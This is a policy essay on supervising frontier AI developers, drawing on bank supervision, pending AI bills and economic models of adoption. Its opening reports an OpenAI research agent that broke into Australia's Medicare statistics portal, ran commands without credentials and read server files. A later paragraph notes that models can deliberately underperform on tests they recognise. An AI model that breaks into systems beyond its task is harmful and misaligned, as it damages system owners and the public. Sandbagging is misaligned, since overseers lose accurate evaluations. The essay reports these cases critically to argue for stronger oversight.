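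Ministers did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website on 18 June, California time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. It dates the breach to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on the country's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had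 found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later said that the information was aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company did not tell the Australians until 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.

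The agency's cybersecurity team found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. A briefing for the minister on 18 September described the incident as "low impact", with no regulatory implications. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

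Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 23 September 2026). He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

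Noticing therefore took 83 days, from the breach to the email. OpenAI may not have known either for the first 54 days, and a reporting law could have shortened that period only if it also required companies to monitor their agents. OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days, which a legal deadline would have shortened. A named government contact could also have prevented the message from sitting in a public inbox for a day and a half.

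On 10 November, only 48 days after Albanese's disclosure, ministers proposed a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on frontier AI companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. They also accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* covers both announcements). The policy dates from July, but the breach gave ministers a concrete reason to add a regulator and compulsory reporting.

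Most of the delay is still to come. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft law, coverage thresholds or starting date. The parliamentary committee has since published 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports, but Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that none of them changes current law. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. If parliament passed it by the end of that year and copied New York's twelve-month phase-in, the regulator could impose its first penalty about two and a half years after the breach.

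### The FRONTIER Act and preemption

The United States has state laws but no federal one, and the leading federal bill could weaken the states' powers before it replaces them. Under federal preemption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans tried a broad version in 2025, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

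On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower version, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no distinction in the draft between "federalizing" a law and preempting it. The federal transparency and auditing duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion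 Draft* (2026).

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. Hendrix reports that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The sponsors then split the package into separate bills because the whole could have gone to as many as eight committees. They put the safety rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. By mid-September several of the other bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared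 Committee this Summer* that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

The outlook changed on 3 November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and several rival proposals had appeared, including one to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.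 Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Any bill unfinished when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The new majorities don't guarantee that a stronger version will pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. Trahan would still need Republican votes, and probably President Trump's signature.

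If Congress did pass the July version, the bill's main duties would begin at least a year after enactment. A federal law takes effect on the day the president signs it unless its text sets another date. If the bill's preemption clause applied at once, states would lose power immediately, while the federal government would have to wait at least a year and then hire staff. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophe, but such orders are of little use for routine supervision.

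The size of the gap depends on what the clause covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" for developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Read this way, the clause would leave the three existing state laws in force but prevent states from passing stricter ones in response to a new incident. If Congress also overrode the existing laws, as the June draft appeared to do, companies could stop reporting incidents to California before they had to report them to the federal government.

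The case for a national standard is reasonable, since a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them and fifty different audit rules would waste money. But the three current frontier laws are similar enough that the largest developers can follow them together. The case may become stronger after the election, because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and may pass new laws. Congress could address the differences between state laws without creating a gap in regulation by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply and an agency is ready to enforce them. Trahan's reported approach would also avoid most of that gap, because stricter state laws would stay in force.

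### The case for a phase-in period

Lawmakers include phase-in periods because companies need time to write a risk framework and train staff to recognise a reportable incident. Officials also need time to publish guidance and create a secure way to receive confidential documents. If penalties applied on the day a law passed, companies would have to guess what compliance meant, and courts might overturn the first fines.

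During the EU's phase-in, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how a provider can meet its duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it before the Commission could fine anyone. Meta did not sign. Companies may improve their practices once they know that enforcement is coming, so there can be some restraint on their growth during a phase-in period.

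These benefits don't require two years. California allowed three months, and many of the companies its law covers had already promised, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks. Some powers also need less preparation than others. A developer may need months to build an adequate testing programme, but it can answer a question or report a break-in almost immediately. Legislators could therefore let officials ask questions and receive incident reports from the first day, and postpone fines for failing to meet new technical standards.

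The EU delayed both kinds of power until August 2026. For a year, providers had legal duties but the Commission could not compel them to show whether they were complying, so officials lost the chance to learn from the answers before enforcement began. Illinois has a better reason to delay its audits until 2028, because few firms yet know how to audit a frontier developer.

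## What bank supervision shows about fast-growing firms

US bank supervisors have long dealt with firms that outgrow the rules for their size. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, supervises many banks and examines the largest most closely. Silicon Valley Bank, a fast-growing Californian bank, failed in March 2023, about two years after it moved from the Federal Reserve's lighter regime to a stricter one. Two official inquiries then established what its examiners knew and when, details that supervisors rarely make public.

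### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mostly from technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low and start-ups had plenty of cash. SVB put most of the new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. These bonds rarely default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year falls to about 80 per cent of its face value if new bonds pay 4 per cent.

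Interest rates rose from close to zero in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December. By the third quarter, SVB's paper losses on its bonds equalled 110 per cent of its capital, the shareholders' money that protects depositors. Accounting rules let the bank leave most of these losses out of its reported capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

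On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, when California closed the bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) estimates the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

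SVB's managers and directors caused its failure, as both inquiries concluded, but examiners had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of problems that a bank must fix), about three times as many as similar banks. One of its directors had told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

### Where the law was late

The Federal Reserve sorts banks into supervisory groups by total assets. Until 2018 its large-bank group began at $50 billion, a size that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) reached around the end of 2017. Examiners and managers had already begun to discuss moving SVB into that group. Congress then raised the general threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion, although it let the Federal Reserve apply them from $100 billion. The Federal Reserve also raised the threshold for its large-bank group to $100 billion.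 It estimates that this change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years, a period that included much of the bank's fastest growth.

The method of measuring size added a few more months. SVB's assets first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, but the stricter standards depended on an average over four quarters, which did not pass that figure until June 2021. American state AI laws have a similar flaw, because they rely on a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. (The two inquiries date SVB's move to the new group differently. The review says February 2021 and the inspector general June.)

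The stricter rules took effect in stages after SVB crossed the threshold. Some began in July 2022, but SVB would not have faced its first official stress test, a simulation of how a bank would cope with a crisis, until 2024. The liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, did not yet apply either. The Federal Reserve calculates that under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the required assets in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023.

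Filling that gap would not have saved SVB when its customers wanted to withdraw 85 per cent of their deposits within two days. The older rules might have helped, because a measured shortfall would have forced SVB to change its finances while it still had time. But according to the review, SVB might have kept itself small enough to avoid those rules.

### Where examiners were few or reluctant

The large-bank team was not ready when SVB came under its supervision. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which examined SVB, asked head office in March 2021 for 12 more people, to bring the team to 20. Head office approved half of the posts in May and half in June, but the new team was not complete until August 2022. SVB's assets grew from about $161 billion in June 2021 to $211 billion in August 2022, according to the Federal Reserve OIG.

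The Federal Reserve could legally have hired earlier. SVB was clearly about to cross the threshold and had hired consultants in 2020 to prepare. But no bank had crossed it since Congress created the stricter standards after the 2008 financial crisis, and there was no written procedure for the transition. Officials also worried that closer attention would look like an attempt to apply large-bank rules too early.

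While SVB was still in the smaller group, its examiners spent less time on it as it grew. Their hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while assets rose from almost $70 billion to $113 billion, so the time spent per billion dollars dropped from about 113 hours to about 61. The hours recommended under a planning model designed for much smaller banks were even lower, including 50 a year on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay customers who want their money back. In 2020 the Federal Reserve also cancelled five examinations of SVB because it considered technology companies less exposed to the pandemic than hotels or restaurants. The new team spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022.

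By late 2021 the main problem was that supervisors were slow to make decisions. In November examiners issued six findings on SVB's liquidity management. They considered lowering its ratings that autumn, but decided to wait six months and gather more evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. In May 2022 they found serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit. They issued its first ratings under the large-bank system in August 2022, including its first downgrade since at least 2017.

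Examiners then started to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank commits to fixing problems. When SVB failed more than seven months later, officials in San Francisco, Washington and the California banking department were still passing the draft among themselves. Earlier, in February 2021, examiners had told the bank that they were pursuing enforcement over its computer systems, but they later dropped the idea. Some staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had not expected policymakers to support it.

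Neither a lack of legal power nor rapid growth explains these delays. Officials could already lower ratings and require banks to fix problems. SVB had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2021 and $212 billion when it failed, so the new team had more than a year to supervise a bank of roughly constant size.

The team also spent much of that year on other problems. Of the 31 open findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest rates. In June 2022 the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff identified SVB as one of the banks with the largest paper losses, but examiners scheduled a full review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023. Prompt corrective action, a US rule that requires regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls, did not help because SVB's reported capital stayed high.

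People disagree about why the examiners hesitated. The Federal Reserve's review partly blames a change of culture after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general does not blame this change and faults the looser rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own rate increases instead of the 2018 reform.

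Rising interest rates explain why the bonds lost value, but they affected every American bank and do not explain why a repair agreement took seven months to draft. The evidence on culture is weaker because it consists largely of what staff recalled in interviews after a public failure. A simpler explanation that fits both inquiries is that a downgrade needed agreement from many people, and a recent good rating made each of them want more proof.

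A legislature could have removed the lags in scope and powers by amending a few clauses, but supervisors would still have hesitated. Their hesitation would have done less harm if the large-bank team had taken over in 2018, because the team could have spent a year gathering evidence and still acted before most of the growth took place.

### Whether supervision reduces risk

SVB shows how supervision can fail, but a single case is weak evidence about whether supervision usually works. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* treats effectiveness as one of the conditions for using supervision. Effectiveness is hard to study because examiners spend the most time on the banks that worry them. A simple comparison would show that heavily supervised banks are riskier, which could be mistaken for an effect of supervision. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which supervision changed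 for reasons unrelated to a bank's behaviour.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses the relocation of a supervisory office as a natural experiment. In September 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, were lenders that traditionally specialised in home mortgages. The relocation terms were poor, and 37 of the 48 supervision staff resigned. Only two of the 11 who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. A few years later, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

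Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier property investments. The economists measured how much these investments grew as a share of the affected thrifts' assets, and subtracted the growth at thrifts in other districts:

effect = (share after − share before, affected thrifts) − (share after − share before, other thrifts)

If the share rose by 10 percentage points in the affected states and by 3 elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect of losing supervisors would be 7 points. The subtraction removes any change that affected thrifts everywhere, such as a national property boom. The study focuses on federally chartered thrifts, which had almost identical rules across the country, so a difference in law cannot explain the result.

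Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, estimates the actual effect at about 7 percentage points of assets, while their 2017 draft put it at up to 5. Either figure is large, because thrifts had so little capital that modest losses on the extra investments could have made many insolvent. The affected thrifts also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look healthier. More of them later failed, and their failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

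Restaffing was slow. In 1986, the national board sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides on the study. The thrifts stopped adding extra risk after outside help arrived, which supports the view that supervision had been limiting their risk-taking.

The Texas economy, which suffered badly when oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, probably does not explain the pattern. The study found no such pattern among similar commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor. Its main limitation is that it covers an extreme event, in which supervision almost disappeared just after deregulation. The results therefore do not show how much safer firms would become if a government increased a working agency's staff by a tenth.

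Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, study a smaller change, the extra attention that each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks gives to the largest banks in its district. A bank may rank near the top in one district while a bank of the same size ranks much lower in another. The economists compared top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the banking industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

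This result is more useful to a government that already has a supervisor and is deciding whether to enlarge it. It also weakens the claim that closer supervision must hold companies back. But matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe, and being the biggest bank in a region may change a bank's behaviour in ways unrelated to supervision. The comparison also does not show which part of the extra attention matters.

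A supervisor's strictness also affects how banks behave. Many state-chartered American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, banks reported worse loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. Kandrac and Schlusche cite this work as evidence that banks put off fixing problems until the stricter examiner returns.

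Because the schedule is fixed, banks cannot choose the more lenient examiner. But the study only compares two supervisors and includes no unsupervised banks. Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures in states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, though this evidence is weaker because states differ in many other ways. For AI, the study suggests that dividing oversight is risky. If California, New York and a federal agency all supervised the same developer, it might postpone expensive changes for as long as the most lenient of them was in charge.

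Strict supervision could do harm that these studies overlook if it led banks to refuse loans to sound businesses. Granja and Leuz (2017) tested this in *The Death of a Regulator* by studying the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The thrifts it had overseen passed to stricter agencies and afterwards lent more to small businesses, apparently because the new supervisors made them fix poor management. The result may not apply to AI, where a supervisor's main tool against a dangerous model might be to delay its release, which has an immediate drawback.

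### The Federal Reserve's changes since 2025

After the inspector general's report, the Federal Reserve agreed to write guidance by the end of 2024 on how to transfer a growing bank between supervisory teams and how soon the new team should be in place. Its priorities changed in 2025. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision that June, wanted examiners to focus on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The same month, the Federal Reserve stopped using "reputational risk" in examinations. In November it published principles under which examiners should reserve formal findings for problems that could materially harm a bank's financial condition.

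It also relaxed its rating system for large banks, which covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a "deficient" rating in any one of these areas meant that a bank was not "well managed", which limited its ability to expand, and created a presumption that officials would take enforcement action. The new system removes that presumption and lets a bank count as well managed with one rating at the milder of the two deficient levels.

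SVB's parent company received that combination in August 2022, with a deficient rating for governance and satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity. Under the 2025 system, those ratings alone would have left it "well managed" seven months before it failed. The bank's own ratings, which examiners had also lowered, would still have counted against the parent.

Between 2016 and 2022, supervision staff across the Federal Reserve system fell by 3 per cent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. The Federal Reserve plans to cut supervision and regulation staff at its head office by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026, from nearly 500 people to about 350.

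Bowman bases her case partly on supervisory ratings. In a June 2025 speech, she said that about two-thirds of the largest institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, even though most met expectations for capital and liquidity. She argued that marking down so many financially sound banks can distract examiners from real dangers. Her argument has some support in the inspector general's finding that the large-bank team supervising SVB concentrated on risk-management processes and paid too little attention to the bank's worsening finances.

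Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review and remained a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the new rating system. He argues that poor management often appears before financial losses do, and that examiners will act later if they have fewer colleagues and less freedom to raise concerns. The SVB case also supports his argument, because examiners criticised the bank's liquidity management in November 2021, before interest rates began to rise.

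On this evidence, Bowman is right about where examiners should look, but her changes make it harder to act on early warnings. SVB's examiners already believed they needed more proof before downgrading the bank. Officials will probably wait longer if they must show that a weakness could cause material financial harm before they issue a finding. A similar standard would restrict AI regulators even more, because weak security or careless testing may be the only visible sign of danger before an accident.

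### How far banking resembles AI

Bank examiners have agreed measures of risk, such as capital relative to losses and cash relative to likely withdrawals, and centuries of bank failures to show which ratios matter. In the SVB case, Federal Reserve staff could calculate that the bank's losses exceeded its capital, yet examiners did not act in time. AI still lacks such measures, and officials who had to rely on disputed test results would find it easier to justify delaying action for further study.

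Bank failures also make it possible to evaluate supervision, because researchers could count failed thrifts and add up what they cost the insurance fund. AI incidents such as the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches are too few and too different from one another for a similar study, so the banking results can't be used to estimate precisely how large the effects would be in AI. The direction of the effects may be the same, because in both industries a company can keep the profits of a risk while other people bear much of the loss.

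Deposit insurance strengthens that incentive in banking. Insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with their money, and a nearly insolvent thrift could gamble on property knowing that the insurance fund would cover much of the loss. AI developers have no such insurance, so their investors can lose everything. A public accident may also drive customers away. Developers might therefore take less risk than unsupervised thrifts did. But investors' losses are limited to what they put in, however large the harm to outsiders, and competition may reward the first company to release a model.

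Deposit insurance also gives the government a well-practised way to deal with failure. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control of SVB on the day it closed. No agency has the staff or procedures to take over a failing AI developer and keep its models secure, and a dangerous model may already have spread beyond the company. An AI supervisor therefore has a greater need than a bank supervisor to act before a failure.

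Faster growth would also put supervisors of AI developers at a disadvantage. SVB grew very quickly for a bank, tripling in two years, which is equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. AI time horizons and the leading developers' revenues have doubled roughly every three to eight months. The Federal Reserve took about 14 months to complete its new supervisory team after SVB officially became a large bank, and the bank grew by roughly 31 per cent in that time. Over the same period, a quantity that doubles every seven months would quadruple, and one that doubles every four months would grow about elevenfold.

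The one clear advantage in supervising AI is the small number of firms. Regulators cannot closely watch all of the thousands of American banks, so they must sort them by size, and SVB's troubled handover resulted from that sorting. A government could give each of today's frontier developers its own team from the start and keep it in place as the company grew. That team would not inherit an overly favorable rating from examiners used to smaller firms. Any company that reached the frontier from outside this group would still present a handover problem, because its first examiners would have to learn about it while it was growing fastest.

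## Granting powers early and making them grow with the firm

A supervisor that oversees a developer from the start needs powers that increase as the developer grows. But a legislature would have to design those powers before anyone knew exactly which ones the supervisor would need.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He cites an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

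The commission's mistake illustrates the case for waiting, because rules written too early may address the wrong danger. They may also protect established companies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that heavy compliance costs can leave only large laboratories able to comply. Early rules can also delay useful products. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability law.

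The case for acting early is that some choices are hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even if the models turn out to harm learning. Engineering choices can also persist. Gans mentions nuclear power, where military priorities shaped the early choice of technology more than safety or efficiency did. A company's political influence also usually grows with its revenue, so a legislature that could pass a restriction this year may be unable to pass it in three years.

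Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For a legislature, this means granting powers that officials can enlarge or reduce quickly as they learn.

### Two economic models of delay

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that could speed up growth but might also cause a disaster. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to the new one. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of them cannot switch back.

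Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, and D the yearly damage after a disaster. A planner acting for society should let the sector switch only if

N − O > pλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − N)/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, p is the current belief that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The brackets contain a trapped sector's losses, which are all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g converts a growing yearly amount into its value today.

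Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. In the economists' numerical example, p starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and about 3 per cent after 40. The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore switch first and the rest should follow, slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, but almost 60 if the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent.

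When a technology could cause damage greater than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, because damage rises with capability. It also reduces the loss from waiting, since most of the benefits lie far in the future and would still be available after a short delay. In sectors where the potential damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

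In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the harm it does to others. A government can correct this with taxes that vary by sector, or by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Either way, it needs the power before a disaster, while sectors can still avoid getting locked into using the technology.

The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and the economists stress how uncertain their inputs are. In their model, the technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. The analysis can therefore support slower deployment, but it is of little use for judging slower research or the dangers of an AI model used only inside the company that developed it.

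Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the risk simply by waiting. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can discover harms only by using the technology. In his model, a planner chooses how much of the technology to adopt in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share adopted in the first period.

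Suppose she can withdraw the technology after discovering harm. With p again standing for her belief that it is harmful, and β for the weight she gives to the second period, the value of adopting it fully at once is

b − pd + β(1 − p)b

If b is 1, d is 3, p is 40 per cent and β is 0.9, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But she will continue in the second period only if the technology has proved safe, so her expected gain from that period is worth 0.54 today. Her total expected gain is 0.34, so she should adopt a technology she would have rejected if she could learn nothing from using it.

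The result is more mixed when adoption is permanent. A planner who expects the technology to do more good than harm should hold back a little, in case she is wrong. One who is mildly pessimistic may want to try it on a limited scale to find out, which she would have no reason to do under lab learning.

The two models therefore differ mainly over whether society can learn about harm without widespread use, and for AI the answer depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real market use. A laboratory can, however, test whether a model finds flaws in software or gives dangerous biological advice before any customer has access. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were discovered without a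 public release of the agents involved. The most severe harms are also among the hardest to reverse, because a developer cannot recall a stolen model. Gans's argument for speed is therefore most convincing for gradual social effects, while Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution is most convincing for catastrophic ones. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while the damage can still be limited.

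In both models, the planner sees evidence of harm as soon as it exists, but a real government may not. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before it told Australia. Gans's case for rapid adoption depends on a government that hears about harm quickly and can act on it, so granting information powers early is valuable whichever model is more accurate.

### Information now, intervention later

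A law could give officials information powers from the first day but keep stronger powers over training or release dormant until the developer met a condition written into the law. This would let legislators act early without guessing at every danger. The condition would apply only to the stronger powers because a company can lose a product to an unnecessary ban, but only some staff time to an unnecessary question.

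*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this sequence to developers' duties. A principle might require a developer to make its systems "safe and secure", while a rule might prescribe the exact test for a dangerous capability. Rules are clearer to companies and easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well, become outdated and can encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build their own expertise. More of the duties can become rules as knowledge improves.

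This advice assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, even though their incentives differ from the public's. It also assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that companies can cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules may be preferable where these assumptions fail. The plan is riskiest before regulators have acquired the expertise to judge companies' practices, because a duty to be "safe and secure" is close to self-regulation if nobody in government can tell whether a company has met it. Some duties, such as a deadline for reporting a break-in, can be precise from the start.

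Officials who learn of an imminent danger in their first week need some way to stop it, so the law should include a narrow emergency power from the beginning. The dormant powers must take effect without another vote, because requiring a new statute would only postpone the legislature's decision until the companies are larger.

### Raising authority without a new law

The simplest method is to write several tiers into the law, so that a company takes on more duties as it grows. The FRONTIER Act and the EU's Digital Services Act both do this. Nobody has to prove wrongdoing before the duties increase, and the company can see the next tier coming. But a company may arrange its affairs to stay just below a boundary. Some laws instead let officials decide which companies belong in the top tier, which makes the boundary harder to exploit but exposes the decisions to politics. As Mehta notes, the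 US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place large financial companies under stricter supervision, tightened its approach to these decisions in 2023 and proposed reversing part of the change in 2026.

A legislature can also delegate the revision of thresholds. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to object and can extend that period by three more. Six months is a long time when a capability doubles every four months, but it is much shorter than the years the Act took. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, which it must do annually from January 2027.

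Officials can also use delegated authority to loosen supervision, as the Federal Reserve did when it raised the threshold for its large-bank group. One safeguard would let an agency extend coverage on its own but require a vote to narrow it. The drawback is that if computing becomes cheap and the law begins to cover ordinary companies, removing them would require a vote. Wills warns that supervision may expand over time until officials no longer focus on the most serious risks.

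A capability trigger ties new duties to what a model can do. For example, a law could require a supervisor's consent for wider internal use once tests show that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. This avoids relying on compute, which is a weak guide to danger, but a developer that runs the tests can postpone them or choose easy ones. Researchers have also found that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. The supervisor would therefore need to set the timetable and choose the testers, and the law could treat a missed test as if the model had shown the dangerous capability.

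Some companies have adopted triggers voluntarily. Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy included commitments to pause, but Mehta reports that the company replaced them in 2026 with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and risk reports. A company cannot rewrite a statutory trigger on its own.

Sunset clauses end a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Mehta proposes them as protection against abuse by the state. A future government could use safety reports to pressure companies it disliked, and regular votes would force it to justify keeping the system. But if the legislature couldn't agree, supervision would lapse just when the developers had become larger. The EU uses a gentler form of renewal for the Commission's power to amend thresholds. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then continues automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. That default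 suits a fast-growing industry better, because lawmakers have a regular opportunity to end the power but don't have to agree to renew it.

### Prompt corrective action

Since 1991, US law has required officials to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Congress created this automatic trigger, called prompt corrective action, after many savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s and critics blamed regulators for acting too late.

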